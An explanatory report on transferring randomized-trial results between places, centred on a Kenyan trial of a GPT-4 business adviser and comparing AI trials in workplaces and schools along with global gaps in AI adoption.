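If no child leaves school because of the programme, a is 1, b must be ½, and enrolment rises by 25 percentage points. But some children might leave, because employers may raise child wages as others move from work to school, and that could tempt families to send a child to work. If a and b are both two thirds, enrolment rises by about 17 points. If every enrolled child dropped out and every other child enrolled, the programme would have no effect on enrolment in the target. This last case is absurd, but all three fit the trial results exactly, because no child can be observed both with and without the payment.

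The official therefore has to judge how closely people's positions without the programme match their positions with it, which a rank correlation measures. The correlation is highest when the people who would do best without the programme also do best with it, and zero when the two positions are unrelated. In the school example, ruling out negative correlations puts the gain between a sixth and a quarter.

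Gechter tested the method on a remedial teaching programme that Pratham, an Indian education charity, ran in both Mumbai and Vadodara. He used only comparable years, excluding one when a third of the Mumbai schools refused to take part and another when riots shortened the school year in Vadodara. The teaching raised third-graders' maths by 0.059 of a grade level in Mumbai and 0.162 in Vadodara. Reweighting the Mumbai result by pupils' starting level to predict the Vadodara effect left an error of 0.081, half the true effect there.

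Among children without the extra teacher who started third grade at level zero in maths, 73% in Mumbai were still there at the end of the year, compared with 52% in Vadodara, so pupils with the same recorded starting level were not the same type. An older method tests whether untreated children with the same starting level do equally well in both cities, and discards the Mumbai trial if they don't. Gechter instead calculated a range for the effect in Vadodara, which depends on the lowest rank correlation an official is willing to consider (1 is the highest possible).

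| Lowest rank correlation considered | Smallest gain in Vadodara | Largest gain in Vadodara |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.95 | 0.058 | 0.268 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.287 |
| 0.7 | −0.062 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | −0.145 | 0.366 |

Every range except the first contains the true figure of 0.162, and the first is closer to it than the reweighted forecast was. But the ranges widen fast. After allowing for chance as well, the Mumbai trial rules out a zero effect in Vadodara only if the rank correlation is above 0.925. Forecasting Mumbai's result from Vadodara's was harder still, because some Mumbai pupils began third grade with third-grade maths and none in Vadodara did. These pupils were only about 2.5% of those in Mumbai, but Gechter had to allow for every possible result for them, from the bottom of the scale to the top. These figures are from a 2015 draft, and Gechter reached the same conclusion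 about the two cities in the version published in 2024.

The older test can also be too lenient. In a 2006 trial in León, Mexico, grants worth about $140 raised the monthly profits of very small businesses by roughly 40% of the grant. Gechter asked what this implied for similar businesses across urban Mexico in 2012. The León trial had only 207 business owners, too few for the test to detect a difference between the two groups, so an official who relied on the test would have applied the León result to the whole country, with a narrower margin of error than the trial had. Gechter's margin included zero whatever rank correlation he assumed. It allows for the small sample and for the greater number of very low profits in the national survey.

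## Who gained from AI business advice in Kenya?

To reweight a trial's results for another place, an official has to know which kinds of people gained. The best evidence on AI business advice comes from a 2023 trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*). Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues gave small business owners an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. They could not detect an average effect on sales and profits. But owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while owners of strong businesses may have done over 15% better.

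### The adviser and the guides

The researchers spent about four months developing the adviser and testing it with Kenyan business owners. Owners sent questions on WhatsApp and got back three to five suggestions. They could type a suggestion's number to get more detail. The researchers also wrote instructions that kept the advice within an owner's means. GPT-4 might recommend venture capital to an owner who asked how to raise money, but the adviser would recommend family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

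One owner ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus and wanted to outcompete nearby stalls. The AI adviser suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen. The owner replied that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers had little money. The adviser could offer ways around such problems, but the owner had to decide which would work there.

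The trial randomly gave 322 owners the adviser and sent the other 318 links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides were meant to rule out the possibility that the adviser seemed to help only because it prompted owners to think about their business, or because they reported higher profits to please the researchers. But hardly anyone used the guides. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned them when describing changes to their business, so the trial in effect compared the adviser with carrying on as usual.

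The owners answered three surveys before they got the adviser or the guides and four over the next two months. Each survey asked for their sales and profits over the past week and month, and the researchers combined the four figures into one index, measured in standard deviations. They called owners who scored below the median before the trial "low performers" and the rest "high performers". About 85% of the owners who were offered the adviser used it at least once. The estimates cover everyone who was offered it, whether or not they used it, as a ministry's forecast would also have to.

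### How strong is the evidence?

On 21 August 2023, before the follow-up surveys, Otis and colleagues pre-registered their analysis by publishing a plan to estimate the average effect and to compare owners by initial performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Gender and ChatGPT use made no detectable difference. Because the split by performance was one of only three planned comparisons, it is less likely to be a chance result than a split found by trying many ways of dividing the sample.

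The table gives estimates, in standard deviations, from 2024 drafts of the paper. The researchers capped the top 1% of values to limit the effect of outliers, and capped the top 5% as a check.

| Group | Effect, top 1% capped | 95% confidence interval | Effect, top 5% capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.13 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +0.10 |
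| Gap between the two groups | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.23 |

The evidence that weaker businesses lost is fairly strong, because the interval excludes zero and the estimated loss is larger under the stricter cap. The evidence that stronger businesses gained is only suggestive. The interval for their gain just includes zero, and the estimate falls by nearly half under the stricter cap, so a few businesses with very high sales or profits probably account for much of it. They can't account for all of it, since Otis and colleagues (2024) found that the whole distribution of results shifted up for high performers and down for low performers.

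The gap between the groups is better established than the high performers' gain, but it has shrunk with each revision, from 0.27 SD in the 2024 drafts to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and just over 0.20 in the published paper. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues corrected for having run several tests. If the adviser had no effect, the corrected probability of a gap at least this large would be about 2%, compared with 9% for the high performers' gain.

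The study detected no average effect, but the interval extends to 0.16 SD, which would be a worthwhile gain from a tool that cost a few dollars per owner. Programmes with human trainers cost hundreds of dollars and raise profits by about 10% on average. Otis and colleagues pointed out in February 2024 that studies of those programmes have rarely compared weak businesses with strong ones, so human advice may help and harm the same kinds of people as AI advice does.

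### Who took part

The researchers recruited the owners through adverts on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook, which invited people to a short paid survey and didn't mention AI. They kept only those who ran a business, passed simple attention checks and completed all three early surveys. This screening reduced later dropout, and 97% of the owners answered every survey.

The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Only 10% had never attended college, 68% were men, and 16% had a business that was at least three years old. According to the appendix, about a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for MIT Sloan Management Review, says 80% had never used it or anything similar, but the two figures cannot both be right. If the appendix is correct, the trial measured the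 effect of adding a tailored adviser to ChatGPT for many owners, rather than the effect of using AI for the first time.

The trial left out Kenyans who had no internet connection, did not use Facebook or could not comfortably read and write messages. It included few people with little schooling or many years in business, and probably few who were too busy for repeated surveys. Women made up about a third of the sample. Nine out of ten participants had been to college, so the sample is far from typical of Kenyan traders. It may still be more representative than a sample recruited through Facebook adverts in other countries, as the researchers argue, because Facebook is so widely used in Kenya.

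Many of the "low performers" were young graduates whose new businesses were not yet earning much. The label is misleading because it suggests poor street vendors. The trial shows little about how a 50-year-old vendor who left school at 12 would fare with the same AI adviser.

### Two explanations from the same messages

Otis and colleagues changed their explanation for the gap between high and low performers. In the first draft, from December 2023, they wrote that low performers did worse because they asked for help with "much more challenging" tasks. In the published version, they concluded that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

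To test the first explanation, the researchers used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They scored each question by whether it was closer to one from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. The extremes were an owner who wrote that losses had made the shop bankrupt and an owner who had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding. High performers' questions scored 0.22 SD lower for difficulty, but the interval ran from 0.47 lower to 0.04 higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

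To test the second explanation, the researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which group the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group. It did no better when guessing from the adviser's replies. They then compared how owners described the changes they had made. High performers with the adviser mentioned more specific ideas. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. Low performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than low performers without it. Discounts reduce profits if they don't bring in enough new customers.

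This account is plausible, but the trial did not test it. A lottery decided who got the adviser, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, so nobody knows whether the discounts caused the losses. According to the appendix, 55% of high performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of low performers. The adviser raised the low performers' share to about 53%, close to that of high performers without it. Discounts may suit strong businesses better than weak ones, or something else may have caused the losses.

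The later analysis did not rule out the first explanation either. The program that could not tell the two groups apart tested for any difference in a small sample, while the earlier measure tested for one specific difference and found weak signs of it. The plan had included seven sets of survey questions on possible causes, such as management practices and time management, but the answers showed no consistent pattern. Both explanations therefore come from searches the researchers made after they knew the result.

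An official in another country needs to know whether the AI adviser fails on hard problems or fails people who can't tell good advice from bad. If it fails on hard problems, it will hurt experienced traders who are earning little because of a drought and help beginners who are earning well because a new road has brought customers. If it fails people with poor judgement, it will help those experienced traders and hurt the beginners. Both forecasts fit the Kenyan results, because low profits there may have gone along with both hard problems and poor judgement. In that case, initial profit is like language skill in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a measurable stand-in for whatever really changes the effect.

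The remedies differ too. If the problem is judgement, a human coach might help an owner choose among the suggestions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for this, and that the experiment is "just a few tweaks away" from helping nearly everyone. But if weak businesses lose because they lack money or customers, a coach may not help them.

### Applying the result elsewhere

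Suppose an official ignores these doubts and applies the reweighting formula to the published figures, rounded to a 15% gain for high performers and a 10% loss for low performers. If half the owners are high performers, the forecast is a gain of 2.5% (0.5 × 15% − 0.5 × 10%). If a fifth are, it is a loss of 5% (0.2 × 15% − 0.8 × 10%). The forecast is zero when 40% are high performers.

Both forecasts are imprecise. Given the margins of error in the 2024 drafts, the first ranges from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 11%, and the second from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 1%. The break-even point also depends on how many extreme values the researchers cap. Measured in SDs, it is about a third of owners when they cap the top 1% of values and nearly 60% when they cap the top 5%.

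A bigger problem is that the official cannot count the high performers. High performers are the owners above the median of these 640. If the official uses the local median instead, half of the owners will always be high performers, and the forecast will be a 2.5% gain everywhere, including Nairobi and rural Rwanda.

The definition of a high performer depends on who happened to see the adverts. If only the stronger half of the owners had signed up, the median would have been higher, and about 160 people whom the study counted as high performers would have been counted as low performers without any change in their businesses.

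The official could instead set a fixed cut-off at the median Kenyan participant's profit and count the owners who earn more. That share would at least vary from place to place, but the method assumes that a given profit means the same thing everywhere. The sample's average profit before the trial was about 19,550 shillings a month. A vegetable seller who makes half of that may be the best trader in a poor village, while a phone shop in a rich suburb that makes twice as much may be badly run. If skill determines who gains, a cut-off in shillings would put both in the wrong group. In a region where nearly everyone earns less than the poorest Kenyan participants, there is no estimate from the trial for most people.

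These calculations show only how much the answer could depend on who lives in a place. To forecast results for an actual country, researchers would have to find out what separates the owners who gained from those who lost, and measure it in a way that works outside the sample.

### Trials in Uganda and Tanzania

Two later trials are testing AI advice for business owners in neighbouring countries. Neither team has published results.

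The Ugandan trial is closer to the Kenyan one. According to its registration, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), it covers 332 entrepreneurs in and around Kampala, half of whom received a customised language model in November 2025. The researchers are measuring sales, profits and business practices over a year, compared with two months in Kenya, so they may see whether weak businesses recover as their owners learn which advice to ignore. The firms are also more established. *Solving the mentorship gap in emerging markets* (Elliott, 2026) describes beauty parlours, furniture makers and shops, typically with premises and several employees. The researchers trained the owners to use the tool and made sure it worked on their phones.

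But the trial is about half the size of the Kenyan one. If its surveys are as precise, it would detect a gap of 0.27 SD between strong and weak businesses less than half the time, and a gap of 0.20 SD only about a quarter of the time. The researchers balanced the two groups on gender, sector and an index that includes earlier AI use and mentoring, but the public registration does not mention a comparison by initial profits. If they make one, the dividing line will again be their own sample's median, so a "low performer" with a workshop and three employees might have been a high performer in Kenya.

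The Tanzanian trial includes people a WhatsApp trial would miss. BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh, reports that only 24% of women and 37% of men in Tanzania say they have mobile internet access. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana describe an assistant that people can call free from a basic phone and question aloud in Kiswahili. They randomly assigned 3,000 current and would-be business owners to receive the assistant, five recorded lessons about credit, both or neither. IPA, a research organisation helping to run the trial, expects results in 2027.

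This trial can show whether people without smartphones use an AI adviser and what they ask it, but it can show much less about who earns more. Its main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge, and confidence and access to advice. The researchers treat weekly income as exploratory and don't list profits as an outcome. They plan to interview about 300 people in each group, enough to detect effects of about 0.23 SD, which is more than twice low performers' loss in Kenya. They also expect the assistant to raise owners' confidence in solving business problems. Higher confidence would not show that their businesses are doing better, since an owner can feel well advised while cutting prices too far.

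## Do other AI trials find the same winners?

In Kenya, AI advice seems to have helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones, but researchers who study employees mostly report that the least skilled gain the most. In schools in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already ahead gained more. To compare these results, a reader needs to know who counted as weak, what people did with the AI, and whether they still had it when the researchers measured the outcome.

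### Employees with an AI assistant

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, the agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more, while the rate for the most experienced agents changed little. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) lists similar findings from other workplaces. Among 758 management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. In three experiments with 4,867 software developers, the less experienced gained more from an AI coding assistant.

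At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who benefited from AI depended on the outcome measured. The company randomly gave some of the agents who handle complaints on its Taobao shopping site an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that chats became shorter, mainly among agents who had poor customer ratings before the trial. Those agents' ratings also rose the most, while ratings fell among the top fifth of agents. The assistant had no detectable effect overall on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, but that number rose among the top fifth.

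AI narrowed the gap in ratings between Taobao's agents, but partly because the best agents got worse, and the average customer was no more likely to have the problem solved. The agents handle several chats at once. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that already worked.

Online shoppers show a similar pattern. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven randomised experiments from 2023–24 on a large platform where mostly small businesses sell to customers abroad. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Better search and product descriptions raised sales by 2–3%, and AI-written advertising made no detectable difference. New, infrequent and low-spending shoppers responded most. Buying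 more benefits them only if they wanted the goods, though shoppers overall did not return more goods or leave worse ratings.

The platform's sellers are closer to Kenya's business owners. Small and new sellers may have gained more than others, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The sellers had an easier task than the Kenyans, because the platform ran the tools and the sellers did not have to decide which advice to follow.

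### An education gap that AI nearly closed

An employer usually hires people with similar schooling for the same job, so workplace trials provide little evidence about people with different levels of education. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and replied with a diagnosis and a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

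Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. The AI assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD. This narrowed the gap to 0.139 SD, about a quarter of its original size.

Everyone then answered more questions about the same problem, including what had caused it, without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did about 0.17 SD better than those who had not, so they had learned something, but they were still 0.20 SD behind the more educated group. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even when they made little effort, but did much better on the unaided questions only if they had also worked hard at the task.

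The evidence that AI narrowed this gap is strong, because the difference is large and Cruces and colleagues had registered their two education groups in advance. The experiment is weaker evidence about poor regions, because it took only about 20 minutes and the task required no knowledge of a particular business or place. Every participant also had a personal computer and had finished high school, so the least educated people in the study had more schooling than many adults in the countries where donors want to expand AI.

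### Better work with AI, or more learning?

People can do better work with AI but learn less from doing it, so a trial that measures only their work with AI can miss the loss in learning. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. These pupils did 48% better than other pupils during practice but 17% worse on the exam, which they sat without AI.

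*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) covers 14 randomised trials that compared learners with and without AI on tests where nobody could use it. The average gain from AI was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). One of the trials, run in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues, also tested a version of its AI tutor that withheld direct answers. Pupils who used that version did about as well on the exam as pupils with no AI.

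Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and a lottery decided who could use AI. Those with AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an immediate unaided test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance.

Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and they still seemed to be ahead a week later. About 9% had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but a week later, when everyone wrote without it, their essays scored no better. This is a weak test by itself, because the group had only about seven students and they had chosen to use AI that way, but it matches other evidence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues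 of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, whose homework scores rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes add that the drop in exam scores was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest.

Reviews of this research may also be inconclusive because they mix studies that allowed AI during the test with studies that did not. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses, some of which allowed AI in the test, and estimated an average effect on learning of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people practised reading comprehension, half of them with AI. After the researchers took the AI away, those who had used it solved fewer problems and skipped more.

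Who appears to benefit can depend on whether people are tested with or without AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Performance with AI is the right measure for a clerk who will always have the assistant, but unaided performance matters more for a pupil who will sit an exam alone or a farmer whose subscription ends with the donor's grant.

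### Pupils in four poorer countries

Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school in Edo State, Nigeria, used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on GPT-4, in teacher-led after-school English sessions for six weeks. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 SD, but the test also covered digital and AI skills taught in the sessions. Contractor and Reyes exclude those skills and find a gain of 0.24 SD in English among 759 pupils. The pupils also did 0.21 SD better in their regular school exam, which covered work from the whole year.

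Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than weaker ones. Pupils who attended more sessions also improved more, though keen pupils may have attended more and learned faster anyway. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the researchers' code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. That makes calculation errors unlikely but does not show that another state would get the same result.

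Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning, a version of the AI assistant Gemini that leads pupils towards an answer. Google and its partners enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. In half the classrooms, chosen by lottery, teachers used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. This raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49).

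Pupils who were already good at maths gained considerably more. The gain was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in starting maths score. On that estimate, a pupil one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD and a pupil one SD above about 0.45 SD. Starting reading scores made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.31 SD for girls and 0.23 SD for boys, a difference too small to show that girls gained more. In ordinary lessons, girls finished the term 0.32 SD behind boys who had started with the same score, so even if the extra gain for girls was real, it closed only about a quarter of that gap.

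The effect also differed by grade. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD with Gemini, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with it than without it. Only 16 of the classrooms were grade 7, so the small loss is uncertain, but a gain as large as grade 8's looks unlikely for grade 7.

Google reports that pupils gained 0.016 SD per hour of use and concludes that more use brought more benefit. But the lottery decided only which classrooms had Gemini, not how many hours each pupil spent on it. The hourly figure is roughly the average gain divided by the average of about 15 hours of use, so it does not show that a pupil who attended twice as often would learn twice as much.

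Rising Academies, a school network, built Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use on WhatsApp. For *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) randomly chose five of the network's schools in Ghana to use Rori for an hour a week during study periods and six to continue without it. Over about seven months, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 points on a 35-point test and the others by 2.1, an effect of 0.36 SD.

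This is the largest of the four effects and the least certain. The researchers calculated the standard error as if they had assigned 477 pupils individually, but they assigned 11 whole schools, and pupils in the same school share teachers and much else. If differences between schools accounted for 15% of the variation in pupils' progress, the standard error would be about 2.7 times as large, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

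The trial also shows little about who gained. Henkel and colleagues did not compare effects by sex, starting score or attendance. A quarter of the 637 pupils who took the first test missed the second, mostly because they attended school irregularly, and these pupils had started with lower scores. About 30% of pupils in schools with Rori missed the second test, compared with 20% in the others. If the pupils who missed it in the Rori schools were those who had learned least, the estimate is too high. In any case, the result describes pupils who come to school regularly.

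Brazil's trial was much larger and tested an older kind of AI. In 2019 the state of Espírito Santo let economists randomly assign Letrus, an automated system that marks essays and gives feedback, among 178 public high schools with about 19,000 pupils. Ferman, Lima and Riva, in *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, compared Letrus with a version that added human graders. Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, reports that both raised scores on the national exam's essay by 0.094 SD, so the human graders added nothing detectable.

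Vota also argues that the trial missed the weakest pupils. The state had chosen schools that were ready for online technology. Of these, 93% had broadband, compared with 80% of schools across the state, and only one was rural. The result is good evidence for final-year pupils in towns with broadband, but a rural school without it would need to get connected first.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

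One explanation is that AI helps weaker people with simple tasks and stronger people with complex ones. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) rate a task's complexity by how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how far its parts depend on one another and how much context it needs, and call it complex if it scores high on at least three of these. In the studies they reviewed, novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. This fits the difference between answering a refund complaint and running a food stall. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so the common belief that AI helps the least skilled most may be due in large part to the tasks that researchers chose.

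The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, because studies of the same occupation disagree. Less experienced developers gained more in the three experiments with coding assistants. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

The evidence so far is against another explanation, that AI narrows gaps among people in one job but widens them across a whole population. A trial inside a company misses everyone the company would not hire, who may be the people least able to use AI. But the gap narrowed in the Argentine experiment, which included people with a wide range of schooling, and widened among the Kenyan owners, nine in ten of whom had been to college. The explanation might still hold for people who never finished school, since the Argentine experiment left them out and the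 Kenyan one can have included very few.

The remaining explanation is that the result depends on whether users have to judge the AI's advice. If they can hand in an AI draft unchanged, using it takes no skill, and the weakest users gain most. For example, if the draft is worth 80 points, someone who would have scored 40 alone gains 40, someone who would have scored 70 gains 10, and someone who would have scored 90 loses 10.

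Now suppose that the AI offers several suggestions and the user must choose one. Let p be the chance of choosing a good one, G the gain from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. The expected gain is

pG − (1 − p)L.

If a good suggestion raises monthly profit by $20 and a bad one lowers it by $10, an owner who chooses well 70% of the time gains $11 on average, and one who chooses well 20% of the time loses $4. The tool would then help owners with good judgement and harm those with poor judgement, as it may have done in Kenya. With a newer model that made fewer bad suggestions, judgement would matter less.

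The Argentine task was close to the first case, since people who relied heavily on the assistant did well with little effort. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) studied a task closer to the second. In the study, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent three days learning how AI language models work. A lottery decided whether each student could use only ChatGPT or anything except AI. ChatGPT raised the average exam score. Skill in using AI, meaning the ability to ask precise questions and check the answers, predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of this skill gained little or did worse.

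This supports the judgement explanation only weakly, because students rated their own skill before the study. They were also studying AI, so those who rated themselves highly may simply have been more interested in the subject.

Pupils in Sierra Leone had little advice to judge, because Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. They had to do the maths themselves, and those who knew more maths could do more of it. A broader version of the explanation would be that stronger people gain more when the tool leaves more of the work to the user. The table compares the trials on all three explanations.

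| Trial | Task | Range of people | What the user had to add | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, mostly in the Philippines | Simple | One job | Little | Weaker agents |
| Alibaba | Simple | One job | Little | Weaker agents; the best did worse on ratings |
| Argentina | Simple | Wide range of schooling | Little | Less educated people |
| Kenya | Complex | Mostly college-educated | A choice among suggestions | Stronger businesses |
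| Texas | Complex | One university | Good questions and checking | Students who rated themselves skilled with AI |
| Sierra Leone | Learning maths | Whole school classes | The maths itself | Stronger pupils |

The simple tasks are also the ones in which users had little to add, so these trials can't show which of the two matters.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature and keeping the others the same. For example, they could give shop owners a hard problem, such as what to stock before the harvest, and randomly give each owner either five AI suggestions or the one an experienced local trader picked from those five. If weak owners lose only when they have to choose, poor judgement is probably the cause. If they lose either way, the problem may be too hard for the AI, or they may lack the money to act on good advice. Repeating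 the experiment with an easy problem would show how much the difficulty matters.

The researchers would also need to measure judgement separately from profit. Before the lottery, they could ask owners to rank pieces of advice with known results. To test whether the range of people matters, they would need to recruit owners with very different amounts of schooling, then compare the gap among all the owners with the gap among the college-educated.

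Some experiments have changed how people use the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered learners to do more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Unaided scores rose in four, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In Texas, Anand and Idan gave some beginners a map of which topics to study and in what order, and their results became less unequal. Both findings suggest that the design of a tool affects who gains. They do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of judgement, because learners who get more structure have both an easier task and fewer choices to make.

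### Which trials get run and published

The pattern of winners may also reflect where companies and researchers choose to run trials. Managers at the online retail platform chose the uses of AI they thought most promising. Google and Rising Academies tested their own tools, and Google's partners placed a trained monitor in each Sierra Leonean school to charge devices and fix technical problems. This is the same site selection bias that made Opower's first ten trials misleading.

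Site choice can affect who gains as well as the average gain. Alibaba trained its assistant on past service chats, and Ni and colleagues note that the assistant in the earlier customer-support study may have spread the best agents' habits to the others. Only organisations with many skilled workers and good records can build such a tool, and novices have the most to learn from it. A ministry without records of good farm advice in the local language could not expect the same benefit for its weakest farmers.

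Selective publication may add to the problem. A surprising difference between groups is easier to publish than no difference, and researchers who compare many groups may report only the striking differences. The Argentine and Sierra Leonean teams registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. Google says it will release reports from similar trials in several countries as they finish, which would help most if it included the disappointing ones.

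Rori's next trial could show how much the first result depended on where the tutor was tested. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes an initial plan for a small study that included government schools and private schools outside Rising Academies, the network that built the tutor. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a larger trial with 45 schools of different types and about 8,100 pupils. The researchers expect the tutor's effect to vary by school type. If pupils in government schools gain much less than the first trial's 0.36 SD, that result may have depended on Rising Academies' own schools, or it may have been partly luck.

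## What do trials of AI users miss about gains and losses across a region?

The trials so far compare people who received an AI tool with similar people who did not. A provincial governor also has to think about people who will never use the tool, who compete with its users, or whose jobs depend on customers abroad. If these people lose enough, the region can become poorer even though a well-run trial found gains.

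### People who don't use AI

*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025, people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often, per internet user, as people in low-income countries. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

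Both comparisons leave out people who are offline, so the gap per person is even wider. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, reports that 6.3 billion people now use the internet and about 2 billion do not.

Newer figures cover all generative AI products but divide the world only into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used such a product during the period. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported Microsoft's second-quarter figures in September.

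| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in percentage points is growing, but people in the North have remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for other devices and internet access, so they are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone. Averages for the South also hide lower use in the poorest places. Mahler and colleagues note that in most sub-Saharan African countries, less than 10% of working-age people use AI.

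Deena Mousa, who writes the blog Under Development, reports that 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live beyond any mobile broadband signal and another 60% live within range of one but don't use it. Cost is part of the reason they don't. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest internet-capable device costs about a month's income. Mahler and colleagues calculate that in low-income countries 5 GB of mobile data a month costs more than 15% of an average person's budget. Food takes about 60%, so the data would use up more than a third of what is left.

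Language matters too. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for AI to learn from. These countries differ from others in many ways, so language may not be the whole reason.

Data from devices and websites don't show how many users are women. In Tanzania, fewer women than men have mobile internet, so they probably use AI less. Yet Mahler and colleagues report that women's jobs generally overlap more than men's with what AI can do, because more women work in clerical, professional and service jobs. AI may therefore be more likely to change women's work even where fewer of them can use it as a tool.

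A World Bank survey suggests a much smaller gap. It found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But it covered only registered firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so the survey missed the kind of business most people there run.

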